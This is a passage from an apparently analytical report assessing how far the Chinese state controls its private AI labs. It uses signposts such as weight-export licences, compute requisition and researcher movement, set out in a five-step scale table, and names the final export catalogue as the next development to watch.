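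Where the weights and training code are kept also matters. If a ministry ran a closed model on its own machines and officials could modify it, that would show that the state had more access than the public. A contract would show the same if it let the government choose what a new general-purpose model should learn and keep the only copy. Party committees, model filings and visits by senior leaders are not evidence either way, because we would expect them whether or not frontier capability was moving to the state.

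If experienced researchers from DeepSeek or Moonshot began publishing papers at Peng Cheng or the Shanghai laboratory, and those institutes' general-purpose models quickly improved, the state would be gaining the means to build successors. Researchers moving the other way would suggest that the private labs still offered better careers.

### China on the five-step scale

| Signpost | Highest step | Present step | Main evidence |
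|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment of public models | Routine | Routine | Public registers |
| Travel approval for private AI researchers | Routine | Routine | Unnamed sources |
| Canceling a foreign takeover of an AI company | Used once | Used once | Official order, carried out |
| Licenses for exporting model weights | Threatened | Threatened | Published draft |
| Requisition of a lab's compute or weights | Latent | Latent | 2010 mobilization law |
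| State-directed frontier training run | Latent | Latent | State institutes with smaller models |

China controls its private AI labs more routinely than the United States does, but there is no public evidence that it has reached "substituting" on any signpost. If the private labs stopped working, the state could run the models they have already published and keep its own institutes going, but it could not yet train a successor as good as theirs.

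The final version of the export catalogue is the next thing to watch. Comments closed on November 15, and on December 3 *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described it as a proposal. If the ministry adopted the draft and regularly required licenses for weights, that grade would rise to "routine," but the state would gain control only over exports. The application process could matter more. If labs had to submit working copies of their weights and code for inspection, and officials could keep them, the state would have taken its first clear step beyond steering China's labs and toward being able to replace them.
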